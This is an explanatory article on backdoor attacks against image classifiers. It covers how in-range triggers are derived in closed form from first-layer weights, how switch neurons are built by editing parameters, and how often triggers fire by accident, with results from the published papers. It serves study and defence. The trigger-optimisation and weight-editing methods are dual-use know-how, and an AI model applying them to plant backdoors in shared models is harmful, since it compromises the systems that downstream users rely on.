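# Backdoor triggers built from valid inputs: how they are optimised, how well they work and how they are noticed

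## What is a backdoor trigger, and when is it a valid input?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so tests on ordinary data give good results and no reason to suspect a backdoor. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return one label, or class, from a fixed list. For these classifiers, the trigger is usually a small patch of pixels, and the backdoor usually makes the model give any picture with the patch a label the attacker chose, called the target class.

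An attacker has to send a backdoor trigger through the same interface as everyone else's data. If that interface accepts only pixel values from 0 to 255, a trigger that needs a value of 400 is useless, however strongly the model would have responded to it. The attacker therefore has to find a pattern that the interface accepts and that the model responds to strongly.

### A sticker on a stop sign

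The standard early example is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists as the first backdoor poisoning attack. The researchers used a dataset of 8,612 photographs containing US traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the signs in some of the training images, relabelled the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, and trained a detector on the result.

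The detector then classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the backdoor. Pictures of a bomb and a flower worked slightly better as triggers (94.2% and 93.7%). The researchers also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph of one sign can't measure how reliably a physical trigger works, but it shows that a trigger need not be a digital edit.

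### Neurons, weights and activations

A neural network consists of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers x₁, x₂, …, multiplies each by its own weight w, adds up the products, and adds a constant b, the bias. In the first layer the incoming numbers are the input features themselves, for instance pixel values. The neuron then passes the total through a fixed function, very often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation:

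activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A ReLU neuron with weights 0.5, −1 and 2 and a bias of −0.5 has an activation of 0.4 on the input (0.8, 0.1, 0.3), because 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the middle feature rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the total falls to −0.4 and the ReLU outputs 0. Increasing a feature raises the total if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. For first-layer neurons, this is enough to derive an exact formula for the best trigger values.

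Later layers do the same with the activations of earlier ones, and the last layer produces one score per class. The class with the highest score becomes the label. Training adjusts the weights and biases (together, the parameters) until the network's labels match those given in the training examples. In the traffic-sign detector, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active if and only if the trigger was in the picture. Training on the altered examples had produced these groups without anyone designing them.

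### Stamping a trigger on an input

Cao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, write the triggered input as

x′ = x(1 − m) + δm

Here x is the original input, written as a list of numbers. The mask m is a list of the same length, with a 1 at each position the trigger occupies and a 0 elsewhere, and δ is the list of trigger values. The formula multiplies position by position, so it keeps the original value where m is 0 and replaces it with the trigger's value where m is 1. With four pixels (120, 30, 200, 90), a mask (0, 0, 1, 1) and trigger values 255 and 0 at the last two positions, the triggered input is (120, 30, 255, 0). *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) uses the same formula with Δ in place of δ.

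Because the trigger overwrites the original pixels, an attacker only has to check once that δ respects the limits, whatever the picture x. If the attacker adds the trigger to the picture instead, whether the result respects the limits depends on x as well. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) shifts the original pixel values by a chosen amount (16, 32 or 64 on the 255-point scale, among others) to make the pattern less visible, then clips any value past a limit back to that limit. Adding 32 to a pixel of 240, for example, gives 272, which is clipped to 255, so the pixel changes by only 15. An added trigger is therefore weaker on some pictures than on others. *Checkerboard* (2026) leaves clipping out of its derivation of an added trigger for convenience. With clipping included, the exact best pattern generally depends on which images the attacker expects to meet.

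Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model labels correctly. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a model as backdoored if it meets a condition on each. It must assign triggered inputs to the target class with probability at least 1 − ε, for some small ε, and its error rate on clean inputs must exceed the error bound for an honestly trained model by no more than a small constant c.

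Attack success and clean accuracy both need careful interpretation. Choudhary and colleagues' condition on attack success covers only inputs that do not already belong to the target class. This exclusion matters because, with ten equally common classes, an accurate model that ignores the patch will still put about 10% of all stamped images in the target class, where they belong. Clean accuracy is an average, so it can hide larger losses on particular classes. In the traffic-sign experiment, the average accuracy of the detector with the bomb trigger fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, but its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.

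### Three meanings of "valid"

Researchers use "valid" to mean different things. Cao and colleagues require every trigger value to lie between the lowest and highest values its feature may take, and they describe the resulting input as "still valid to the classifier". In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, a study of programs that make artificial test images, Riccio and Tonella (2022) call an input valid if a human expert could confidently give it a label from the domain. A square of random static meets Cao and colleagues' requirement but not Riccio and Tonella's.

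An input is *in-range* if every feature lies within its limits. This is the easiest property for software to check, and often the only one it checks. A conventional square-root function is supposed to reject a negative number, as Riccio and Tonella point out, whereas a deep-learning model accepts any array of the right shape. An animal classifier given a picture of a car will return an animal.

An input is *well-formed* if its parts make sense together. For example, a category must be one that exists, an age must agree with the date of birth, and a physical object must be one that somebody could build. This requirement excludes many in-range inputs for tables and physical systems, but almost none for digital images, since any grid of permitted pixel values is an image.

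An input is *in-distribution* if it also resembles the data the model normally receives. This is the strictest of the three conditions, and it is a matter of degree. A 28 by 28 greyscale image has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images, all in-range. An image chosen at random from these would almost certainly be static, which the software would accept even though it looks nothing like a handwritten digit.

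Gu and colleagues' other experiment, on a digit classifier, gives a less extreme example. One of their triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. The pixel's value is in range and the digit stays legible, so the image would also pass the human test. But the researchers had checked that this corner is always dark in the clean images, so a triggered image falls outside the distribution. Although this has drawbacks for an attacker, the researchers wanted a pattern that never occurs naturally so that ordinary digits could not set off the backdoor by accident. In each of the 90 pairings of true digit and target digit, at most 0.09% of images with this trigger failed to get the attacker's label.

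Measuring how closely an input resembles ordinary data is harder than checking that it stays within limits. A common tool is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress ordinary inputs and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar inputs less precisely, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an input is unlike ordinary data. Riccio and Tonella compared two checkers of this type with the judgement of 220 people and found 78% agreement, with the checkers having more trouble on visually complex datasets. Since detectors disagree with people fairly often, "in-distribution" always means in-distribution according to some detector.

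### How preprocessing moves the limits

Even the plain question of range has a trap in it, because the limits depend on where one measures. An ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, but a model rarely receives those numbers. The documentation for PyTorch's *resnet50*, an image classifier in a widely used software library, gives the usual recipe for models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The software rescales each pixel to lie between 0 and 1, subtracts a mean, and divides by a standard deviation, with separate constants for red, green and blue. The limits move accordingly:

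| Channel | Mean | Standard deviation | Pixel 0 becomes | Pixel 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.485 | 0.229 | −2.12 | 2.25 |
| Green | 0.456 | 0.224 | −2.04 | 2.43 |
| Blue | 0.406 | 0.225 | −1.80 | 2.64 |

Suppose an attacker searches for trigger values directly in the model's units, without limits, and ends up with a red value of 4.0. On the 0-to-1 scale, this is 4.0 × 0.229 + 0.485 = 1.40, which is too high for an ordinary image file. Saving the image clips the value to 1, so the model receives 2.25 when it loads the file. A neuron with a weight of 0.5 on that pixel then gets a contribution of 1.12 instead of the 2.0 the attacker expected, a loss of 44%. An experiment that feeds arrays straight into the model skips this clipping and therefore overstates the attack's effect.

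An attacker can also make the opposite mistake and assume a range of 0 to 1 when the model works in normalised units. The resulting trigger is valid but weak, because its red values run only from 0.485 to 0.714 on the pixel scale, about 23% of the available range.

Converting the trigger to pixel values before stamping it solves this problem. *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models* (2022) multiplies the trigger by the standard deviation and adds the mean, so that normalisation does not destroy the pattern. This is correct for values that replace pixels, but for values added to pixels the mean cancels out and only the multiplication is needed. The conversion does not enlarge the range, so the limits in the table still apply.

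Preprocessing can also remove a trigger. One version of the PyTorch recipe resizes the photograph to 256 pixels and keeps only the central 224 by 224. This trims at least 16 pixels from every edge, so a small patch in the corner never reaches the model.

### Two ways to plant a backdoor

In data poisoning, the attacker alters training examples but does not otherwise interfere with training. The attacker may know very little. NIST defines the attack by control over a subset of the training data, which does not have to include control over the labels. In the "clean-label" variant, the attacker can change only the pictures. In the digit experiments of Gu and colleagues, poisoned images making up 10% of the training set were enough to implant a backdoor. The attacker must also be able to put the trigger on an input once the model is in use.

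In weight modification, which NIST calls model poisoning, the attacker changes the parameters of a trained model. Typically, the attacker downloads a popular model from a public repository, edits it and uploads it again. This attacker can read every weight. Hong and colleagues assume the attacker knows the full architecture and parameters and has a few samples of similar data. They report success rates of at least 96% on four image datasets, with an accuracy drop of about three points. Cao and colleagues assume the attacker has no data and doesn't know how the model was trained. Their backdoors succeeded on 100% of triggered images in all ten combinations of model and dataset, and clean accuracy fell by less than three points.

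Both groups call their attacker "white-box". NIST uses that term for an attacker who knows the training data as well as the parameters, and calls one who knows only the parameters "grey-box", so the labels in different papers do not always match.

Trigger design depends on what the attacker knows about the weights. Someone who modifies the weights can read them first and calculate a trigger to suit them, whereas someone who poisons data usually has to choose a pattern before the final weights exist and rely on training to link it to the target class. An attacker who controls training can use either method. Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who runs the whole training process and could have set the parameters by hand, but they still mainly used poisoning.

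### Triggers and universal adversarial perturbations

A backdoor trigger works because an attacker has altered the model, directly or through its training data, to respond to a particular pattern. It is easy to confuse with a universal adversarial perturbation, which also makes a model misclassify many different images. The perturbation, however, requires no tampering with the model, because it exploits weaknesses left by honest training. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) introduced the idea of a single, barely visible pattern that causes a network to misclassify most natural images it is added to. The same pattern often works on other networks. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs of this general kind as "bugs in non-malicious models".

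Tampering lets the attacker use a much smaller pattern. With a patch of 2 by 2 pixels, Cao and colleagues found that their backdoor trigger succeeded 100% of the time, while a universal perturbation optimised for the same setting succeeded 9.84% of the time. Their default test used handwritten digits with 0 as the target class, and about a tenth of such images already show a 0. If they counted those images, 9.84% is roughly what one would expect from a perturbation that had no effect. The comparison favours the backdoor, because universal perturbations normally make faint changes across the whole picture and here they were limited to four pixels.

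An attack can combine the two ideas. In one variant of their method, Hong and colleagues first optimise the trigger so that activations at a chosen layer differ as much as possible between clean and triggered inputs. They then alter the weights in the remaining layers. The first step resembles the search for a universal perturbation, but the attacker then changes the model to make use of the pattern.

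## Which trigger values excite a first-layer neuron most?

Strong triggers are easiest to find for neurons in the first layer, because a first-layer neuron's activation depends on a plain weighted sum of the input features. Cao and colleagues choose one such neuron and look for the in-range trigger values that give it the highest activation:

maximise ReLU(Σ wₙδₙ + b), with lₙ ≤ δₙ ≤ uₙ for every n

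The weights wₙ and the bias b are as before, lₙ and uₙ are the limits of feature n, and the sum covers only the positions in the mask. The attacker has already settled on a mask and a neuron, so the trigger values δₙ are the only unknowns. The answer fits on one line:

δₙ = uₙ if wₙ > 0, and δₙ = lₙ otherwise

For a greyscale image, the trigger that excites the neuron most has a white pixel wherever the weight is positive and a black pixel everywhere else. A trigger computed directly from a formula like this, without a step-by-step search, is called a closed-form trigger.

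### Why the formula is exact

The ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, so the trigger with the largest input also has the largest activation, and the ReLU can be ignored. *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition* (2016), which deals with pictures of what individual neurons respond to, uses the same step. The bias can also be ignored because it is the same for every trigger, which leaves only the sum Σ wₙδₙ to maximise.

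Each δₙ appears in only one term of this sum, and its limits don't depend on the values chosen for the others. We can therefore maximise each term separately, and the largest sum is the sum of these maxima.

Each term is a straight line in δₙ. If wₙ is positive, the line slopes upwards and the term can't exceed wₙuₙ. If wₙ is negative, the line slopes downwards and the term can't exceed wₙlₙ. If wₙ is zero, every value contributes nothing, and taking the lower limit is only a convention. Adding up these bounds gives a ceiling for every in-range trigger:

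Σ wₙδₙ ≤ (sum of wₙuₙ over positive weights) + (sum of wₙlₙ over negative weights)

The trigger in the formula reaches this ceiling exactly, which completes the proof.

There is exactly one best trigger if the highest total is positive and no weight is zero. If the highest total is zero or below, every in-range trigger produces an activation of 0, so the one the formula returns is no better than any other.

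The proof uses only the fact that the ReLU never decreases, so the formula also holds for older activation functions such as the sigmoid. GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is common in language models, does decrease for some negative totals, where it dips slightly below zero. The formula still holds for GELU as long as the highest reachable total is at least zero.

The permitted triggers form a box, and a linear function over a box reaches its maximum at a corner. A 4 by 4 greyscale patch, the default size in Cao and colleagues' experiments, has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 corners, one for each black-and-white pattern. The formula gives the best corner from the signs of the 16 weights.

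### A 3 by 3 example

Cao and colleagues illustrate the formula with a 3 by 3 filter, the nine weights that a neuron in a convolutional layer applies to a small square of pixels. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Row | Weights | Best trigger values | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.2, 0.4, −0.1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.6 |
| Middle | −0.3, −0.9, 0.6 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.6 |
| Bottom | 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.2 |

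The best trigger gives a weighted sum of 2.4. An all-white square gives only 1.1, because its three pixels with negative weights subtract 1.3. A mid-grey square gives 0.55, which is also the average for random patterns. The photographic negative of the best trigger gives −1.3, the lowest possible sum.

Moving a pixel away from its best value lowers the sum by the distance moved times the absolute value of its weight, so some pixels matter more than others. For example, turning the centre pixel from black to white lowers the sum by 0.9, while turning the top right pixel white lowers it by only 0.1.

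The formula gives the same trigger in raw pixel values and in normalised units, because normalisation keeps black as the lowest value and white as the highest. Under ImageNet normalisation, the red channel ranges from −2.12 to 2.25, and the best trigger for this filter is still white where the weights are positive and black elsewhere. Its weighted sum is 8.15, compared with 2.47 for an all-white square. Every value is already at a limit, so later clipping doesn't change the trigger.

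Rounding to the whole numbers used in an ordinary image file also doesn't change the trigger, because 0 and 255 are already whole numbers. Values in between usually shift slightly. For example, 0.37 corresponds to 94.35, which the file stores as 94. For this filter, such shifts could reduce its output by at most about 0.007 in total, so exact storage is only a small advantage. JPEG compression and resizing recalculate pixel values and can change extreme values too.

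In a colour image, the filter has separate weights for red, green and blue, and the formula applies to each channel on its own. Each trigger pixel therefore takes one of eight colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan or magenta. The trigger tends to look like brightly coloured static.

A convolutional layer applies the same filter all over the image. The neurons at different locations therefore share their weights, so the best nine pixel values are the same wherever the attacker puts them. In Cao and colleagues' test with a convolutional network, the attack still succeeded every time after they moved the trigger.

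### How other limits change the answer

An attacker may face limits besides the valid range, such as having to keep the pattern faint or confine it to a few pixels. The solutions below are standard results on maximising a linear function and don't come from backdoor research. The table applies them to the same filter, starting from a mid-grey square with a weighted sum of 0.55.

| What the attacker may do | Best choice | Weighted sum |
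|---|---|---|
| Use any value from 0 to 1 | The limit that matches the sign of the weight | 2.40 |
| Change each pixel by at most 0.1 | The full 0.1, up or down according to sign | 0.92 |
| Change at most three pixels | The three pixels with the most to gain, each moved to its limit | 1.60 |
| Make changes whose squares add up to at most 0.09 | Changes proportional to the weights | 0.98 |
| Use only the values 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.9 for positive weights, 0.1 for negative ones | 2.03 |

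Suppose each pixel may differ by at most ε from its value xₙ in an existing image. The permitted values again form a box, from xₙ − ε to xₙ + ε, so the earlier proof still applies. The best choice is xₙ + ε for a positive weight and xₙ − ε for a negative one, which raises the total by ε Σ|wₙ|. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) use this result in the MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* to show that faint changes can mislead even a linear model.

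If xₙ + ε falls outside the valid range, the pixel is clipped to the nearest limit. Clipping can reduce the gain but not reverse it, because raising a pixel's value before clipping never lowers its value afterwards. So even with clipping, the same added pattern excites a given first-layer neuron most for every image.

As Mądry and colleagues point out, the sum of the absolute weights, Σ|wₙ|, is usually large when the input has many features, so many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. Consider a neuron that receives all 784 pixels of a mid-grey 28 by 28 image, with weights of similar size. Changing every pixel by 8 steps on the 255-point scale can move the total by about 25 times the average absolute weight. The strongest 4 by 4 patch moves it by 8 times that weight, because each of its 16 pixels can change by at most half the range. The faint pattern over the whole image therefore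 moves the total about three times as far as the small, conspicuous patch. Spreading the pattern over the whole image doesn't increase its effect on a 3 by 3 filter, which receives only nine pixels.

When the limit is on the number of changed pixels, the result depends on the starting image. Moving pixel n to its best value adds wₙ(uₙ − xₙ) if the weight is positive and |wₙ|(xₙ − lₙ) if it is negative. These gains are independent, so the attacker should change the pixels with the largest gains, up to the limit. On a white square, the six pixels with positive weights are already at their best values, and turning the other three black gives the full 2.4. On a black square, the best three changes give only 1.7.

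A limit on the total squared change has a different kind of solution. Write dₙ for the change at pixel n, and require Σdₙ² ≤ r². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that

Σ wₙdₙ ≤ √(Σwₙ²) · √(Σdₙ²)

with equality when the changes are proportional to the weights. The best change is therefore dₙ = r·wₙ/√(Σwₙ²), which adds r√(Σwₙ²) to the total. For the example filter, √(Σwₙ²) is about 1.45. The per-pixel limit of 0.1 in the table uses up the same total squared change, 9 × 0.1² = 0.09, but gives a slightly lower sum, because it changes the nearly irrelevant top right pixel as much as the centre one.

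If the limit is loose enough for some pixels to reach the edge of the valid range, those pixels stay there and the others share the rest of the allowance in proportion to their weights. With r = 1, this brings the example to 1.98. Clipping the unrestricted solution instead gives 1.89, because the clipped centre pixel leaves part of the allowance unused.

Limiting the sum of squared values can also produce an invalid input. *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition* defines the picture of a neuron as the input that excites it most among those whose squared values add up to 1. For a first-layer neuron without a bias, that input is the weights themselves, rescaled. In the example, its centre value would be −0.62, which no pixel can have. Setting the negative values to 0 and brightening the rest until the brightest pixels are white produces a valid patch, but its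 weighted sum is 1.97, nearly a fifth below the 2.4 available for this filter.

If each position can only take values from a finite list, the attacker excites the neuron most by choosing the largest value where the weight is positive and the smallest where it is negative. This applies, for example, when a trigger is printed on a printer that can't produce perfect black or white.

All of these solutions except the squared limit and the pixel count treat each feature separately, so they can give an invalid input when the values allowed for one feature depend on the others. For example, many models represent a category, such as a colour, with several inputs, of which exactly one must be 1 and the rest 0. With three colours and weights of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.7, the one-line formula returns (1, 0, 1), which has a total of 1.0 but represents two colours at once. The best permitted input is (0, 0, 1),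 with a total of 0.7. When few combinations are permitted, an attacker can calculate the total for each and keep the one with the highest.

### Why the formula needs no data

The one-line formula uses only the signs of the weights, which are in the model file, and the limits of the features, which follow from the input format. An attacker who has the model can therefore apply it without any training or test images.

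The trigger overwrites the pixels under the patch, so their original values don't matter. Pixels outside the mask may also feed into the neuron, but for a given image they add the same amount whatever the trigger, like a bias. The activation can therefore differ between images, but the best trigger stays the same.

Not every variant has this property. Choosing the best three pixels to change requires some knowledge of the image, as the white and black squares illustrate. An attacker who wanted one set of positions for all images would need to know at least the average brightness at each position. Even with the basic formula, an attacker can't tell from the weights alone how close ordinary images come to activating the neuron.

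Exciting one neuron doesn't usually change the label the model predicts, so Cao and colleagues alter some of the model's parameters to make that neuron's response to the trigger determine the output.

The formula gives the strongest trigger only if the weights have the right signs. In ResNet image classifiers, a step called batch normalisation comes between the first weighted sum and the ReLU. After training, it multiplies the sum by one constant and adds another. A negative multiplier effectively reverses the sign of every weight, so applying the formula to the original weights gives the weakest trigger instead of the strongest.

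### Why it fails for deeper neurons

The proof does not hold for second-layer neurons, because their inputs have passed through the first layer's ReLUs, which are nonlinear. Suppose a trigger has a single pixel δ, and two first-layer neurons have activations max(0, δ) and max(0, δ − 0.5). A second-layer neuron that gives these activations weights of 1 and −2 has a total of 0 for a black pixel (δ = 0), 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel (δ = 0.5) and 0 for a white pixel (δ = 1). Mid-grey excites this neuron most, but the one-line formula can only return black or white.

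The sum may also no longer split into a separate term for each feature. With two pixels, let the first-layer activations be max(0, δ₁ − δ₂) and max(0, δ₂ − δ₁), and let the second-layer weights be 1.5 and 1. White followed by black gives 1.5, black followed by white gives 1, and two equal pixels give 0. The best value for the first pixel therefore depends on the second. A search that starts near black followed by white, and takes only small steps that increase the sum, will stop at 1 and miss 1.5.

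For a deeper neuron, the best trigger can also depend on the rest of the image, which can determine which first-layer neurons are above zero. There may therefore be no single trigger that is best for every image, and an attacker who wants a good compromise generally needs sample images or some substitute for them.

A ReLU network is still linear in pieces. Within each piece, no ReLU switches between zero and a positive output, so every later total is a weighted sum of the pixels, and standard methods can maximise it exactly. This becomes difficult when there are many pieces. One of Cao and colleagues' digit classifiers has 32 neurons in its only hidden layer (a layer between input and output), which can divide the possible values of a 4 by 4 patch into as many as 2.4 billion pieces for a fixed surrounding image.

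A general shortcut is unlikely to exist. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating the maximum output of a ReLU network to within any fixed factor is NP-hard, even with a single hidden layer. A quick exact formula for all such networks would therefore prove that P = NP, which most researchers consider unlikely. They also proved, under another standard assumption, that working through the pieces one by one is close to the best possible general method. These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out an exact answer for a particular small network.

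In *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, Fischetti and Jo (2017) computed the in-range image that most excites each hidden neuron in a digit classifier with three hidden layers of eight neurons. They described the network as a set of linear equations and inequalities, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU, and used an optimisation program to find the images. Each search took less than a second and came with a proof that no better image existed. The images had no recognisable pattern.

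Larger networks were much harder. Fischetti and Jo reported computing times of an hour or more for a network with six hidden layers and 186 hidden neurons in total, which is still tiny compared with practical image classifiers. The usual alternative is gradient ascent, which repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that raises the activation fastest. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes this as a search for a local maximum, an input that no small change can improve. A much better input may exist elsewhere.

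## How closely must an input match the trigger?

The one-line formula gives the pattern that activates a first-layer neuron most. A backdoor also needs that neuron to output zero on ordinary inputs, or the model would give them the attacker's label too. Cao and colleagues alter the neuron's parameters to turn it into a switch neuron, which activates only on inputs close enough to the trigger. The required closeness depends on the neuron's weights and on a number λ that the attacker chooses.

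### The response of a switch neuron

The attacker first sets the neuron's weights outside the mask to zero, so the rest of the picture no longer affects it. The attacker then chooses the bias so that the exact trigger produces an activation of λ, which is 0.1 by default:

b = λ − Σ wₙδₙ

On any other input x, the activation is

max(0, λ − Σ wₙ(δₙ − xₙ))

Each term in the sum is the amount by which one pixel falls short of the trigger's contribution. Where the weight is positive, the trigger value is the upper limit, so xₙ can't be higher. Where the weight is negative, the trigger value is the lower limit, so xₙ can't be lower. Either way, the term is zero or positive and equals its own absolute value:

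activation = max(0, λ − Σ |wₙ(xₙ − δₙ)|)

The sum is now a weighted distance between the input and the trigger, and the neuron responds only if this distance is less than λ.

For the 3 by 3 filter in the previous section, the best trigger has a weighted sum of 2.4, so λ = 0.1 requires a bias of −2.3. An all-white square is at a distance of 1.3 from the trigger, a mid-grey square at 1.85 and a black square at 2.4, so the neuron outputs zero for all three. A white square with two black pixels, one in the centre and one to its left, differs from the trigger only in the top right pixel. That pixel has a weight of −0.1, so the distance is exactly 0.1, which is just enough to keep the output at zero, but the neuron would respond to this square if λ were 0.2.

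### Why the trigger values must be at their limits

If a trigger value lies strictly inside its range, an input can differ from it in the direction that raises the total. That difference adds a negative term, which can cancel shortfalls in other values, so the sum no longer measures the input's distance from the trigger.

Suppose an attacker used a mid-grey square as the trigger for the same filter, again with λ = 0.1. Its weighted sum is 0.55, so the bias would be −0.45. The black-and-white pattern from the formula would then give an activation of 1.95, nearly twenty times the intended trigger's. Close to 60% of random patterns would also activate the neuron.

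No other choice of weights would solve this problem. A neuron's total is positive on one side of a flat boundary and negative on the other. Such a boundary can cut off a small corner of the box of permitted inputs, but any piece that includes the centre contains at least half the box.

The distance formula also assumes that the input is in range. A pixel value of 1.2 at a position with a positive weight would raise the activation above λ, which no valid image can do.

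### The chance of an accidental match

Cao and colleagues estimate how often an input would activate the switch neuron by accident if every pixel were random. They assume that pixel values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that every weight under the trigger has an absolute value of at least α. The probability p then satisfies

p ≤ (2λ)ᵉ / (αᵉ e!)

Here e is the number of positions in the trigger, not the constant 2.718, and e! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to e. For λ = 1, α = 1 and a 4 by 4 greyscale trigger, the bound is 3.13 × 10⁻⁹, or about three in a billion.

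The derivation uses the unweighted distance Σ|xₙ − δₙ|, which must be less than λ/α for any input within a weighted distance of λ from the trigger. The points within λ/α of the trigger form a diamond in e dimensions, with volume (2λ/α)ᵉ/e!. Inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere in a box of volume 1, so the chance of one landing in the diamond can't exceed its volume.

This bound is looser than necessary. The diamond extends equally in both directions along each of its 16 axes, but the trigger is at a corner of the box, so only one direction on each axis is in range. The box therefore contains at most one of the diamond's 2¹⁶ = 65,536 equal parts. Dividing by 65,536 lowers the bound to about 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 21 trillion.

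Most of this selectivity comes from the number of pixels. With λ = α, the tighter bound for a trigger of e pixels is 1/e!, which is one in 362,880 for nine pixels and one in 24 for four.

Both versions treat every weight as equal to the smallest one, so they can greatly overestimate the probability. If λ is no larger than the smallest absolute weight, the exact probability is λᵉ divided by e! and by the product of all the absolute weights. For the 3 by 3 filter with λ = 0.1, this gives 7.1 × 10⁻¹¹. The published bound, with α = 0.1, gives 0.0014, about 20 million times as much. For a 16-pixel trigger with λ = 0.1, the published bound is useless if any absolute weight is below about 0.029, because it then exceeds 1.

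### Real images are not random static

The assumption that pixels are random is a much bigger weakness. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and large areas of an image, such as the background of a scanned digit or an overexposed sky, can be completely black or white. The one-line formula produces only extreme values, so its triggers can resemble these areas.

How often this happens depends on the signs of the weights. If all the weights under the mask are positive, the trigger is a plain white square, and any image that is already white there activates the neuron at full strength. Sixteen independent random signs would all agree only once in 32,768 cases, but training doesn't produce random signs. Many first-layer filters respond to edges, with positive weights on one side and negative on the other. The best trigger for such a filter is a sharp edge between black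 and white, which is common in printed text and on road signs.

A convolutional network also gives each image many chances to match, because it applies the filter at many positions. In Cao and colleagues' digit classifier, a 5 by 5 filter covers 576 positions in a 28 by 28 image. If the pixels were random, the chance of a match anywhere in the image would still be less than three in 100 billion (576 × 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁴). But a real picture could match if it has a single suitable edge or white area anywhere.

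One of Hong and colleagues' standard triggers was a white square in the lower right corner of the image. Some images in SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, were already white there, so the researchers used a blue square instead. Pure blue is as extreme as white, but it is less likely to fill the corner of a street photograph. Hong and colleagues also found that out-of-distribution patterns separated the activations of clean and triggered images better.

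With the one-line formula, the signs of the weights determine the pattern, so the attacker can't choose it freely. In *HAMLOCK*, an attack that combines an altered model with a tampered chip, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) also tried fixing the pattern and changing the weights to suit it. They acknowledge that a clean image with a region very similar to the trigger could activate the neuron, but consider this unlikely if the attacker picks a pattern distinct from natural images.

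### Measured activations and accuracy

Cao and colleagues counted accidental activations in ten combinations of model and dataset. In each, they built a "backdoor path" consisting of the switch neuron and one neuron in every later hidden layer. These later neurons amplify the signal, which raises the target class's score and lowers the others. The trigger covered 4 by 4 pixels, and λ was 0.1.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Clean images that activated the path |
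|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Fully connected | 96.49% | 95.51% | 0 of 10,000 |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 99.03% | 99.01% | 0 of 10,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Fully connected | 81.30% | 81.01% | 0 of 10,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 90.09% | 89.55% | 1 of 10,000 |
| CIFAR10 (small colour photographs) | VGG16 | 92.22% | 91.67% | 0 of 10,000 |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet-18 | 92.16% | 91.33% | 0 of 10,000 |
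| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | VGG16 | 95.83% | 95.76% | 0 of 12,630 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 96.74% | 96.70% | 0 of 12,630 |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 73.51% | 0 of 50,000 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 77.38% | 74.70% | 0 of 50,000 |

Accidental activations were rare, with one in 185,260 tests, but these tests can't confirm probabilities as small as those in the theory. If 10,000 independent images produce no activation, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.03%.

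For the fully connected digit classifier, the 10,000 MNIST images are far from independent tests. The trigger is in the bottom right corner, which is black in nearly all of them. The distance between a black patch and the trigger is always the sum of the positive weights, so nearly every image repeats the same test.

The single activation on Fashion-MNIST is further evidence against the assumption of random pixels. If every weight were at least λ, even the looser bound would predict at most about 0.02 activations across 10,000 images with 576 positions each. Smaller weights would raise that figure, but clothing photographs also contain many flat areas and sharp outlines.

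The attack's 100% success rate in all ten cases shows only that the backdoor works when the trigger arrives unchanged. The trigger overwrites every pixel that affects the switch neuron, so the neuron outputs exactly λ on every triggered image. If the later layers amplify this output enough for the attack to succeed on one image, they will probably do so on others, and Cao and colleagues amplified it about a thousandfold.

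Clean accuracy falls by at most 2.68 points, mainly because the attacker takes over neurons that were useful to the model. When the path is inactive, the model gives the same output as it would with the path's neurons removed. Accidental activations contribute little to the loss. Cao and colleagues picked the first neuron at random, and suspect that a random choice is more likely to harm accuracy on ImageNet because the task is more complex.

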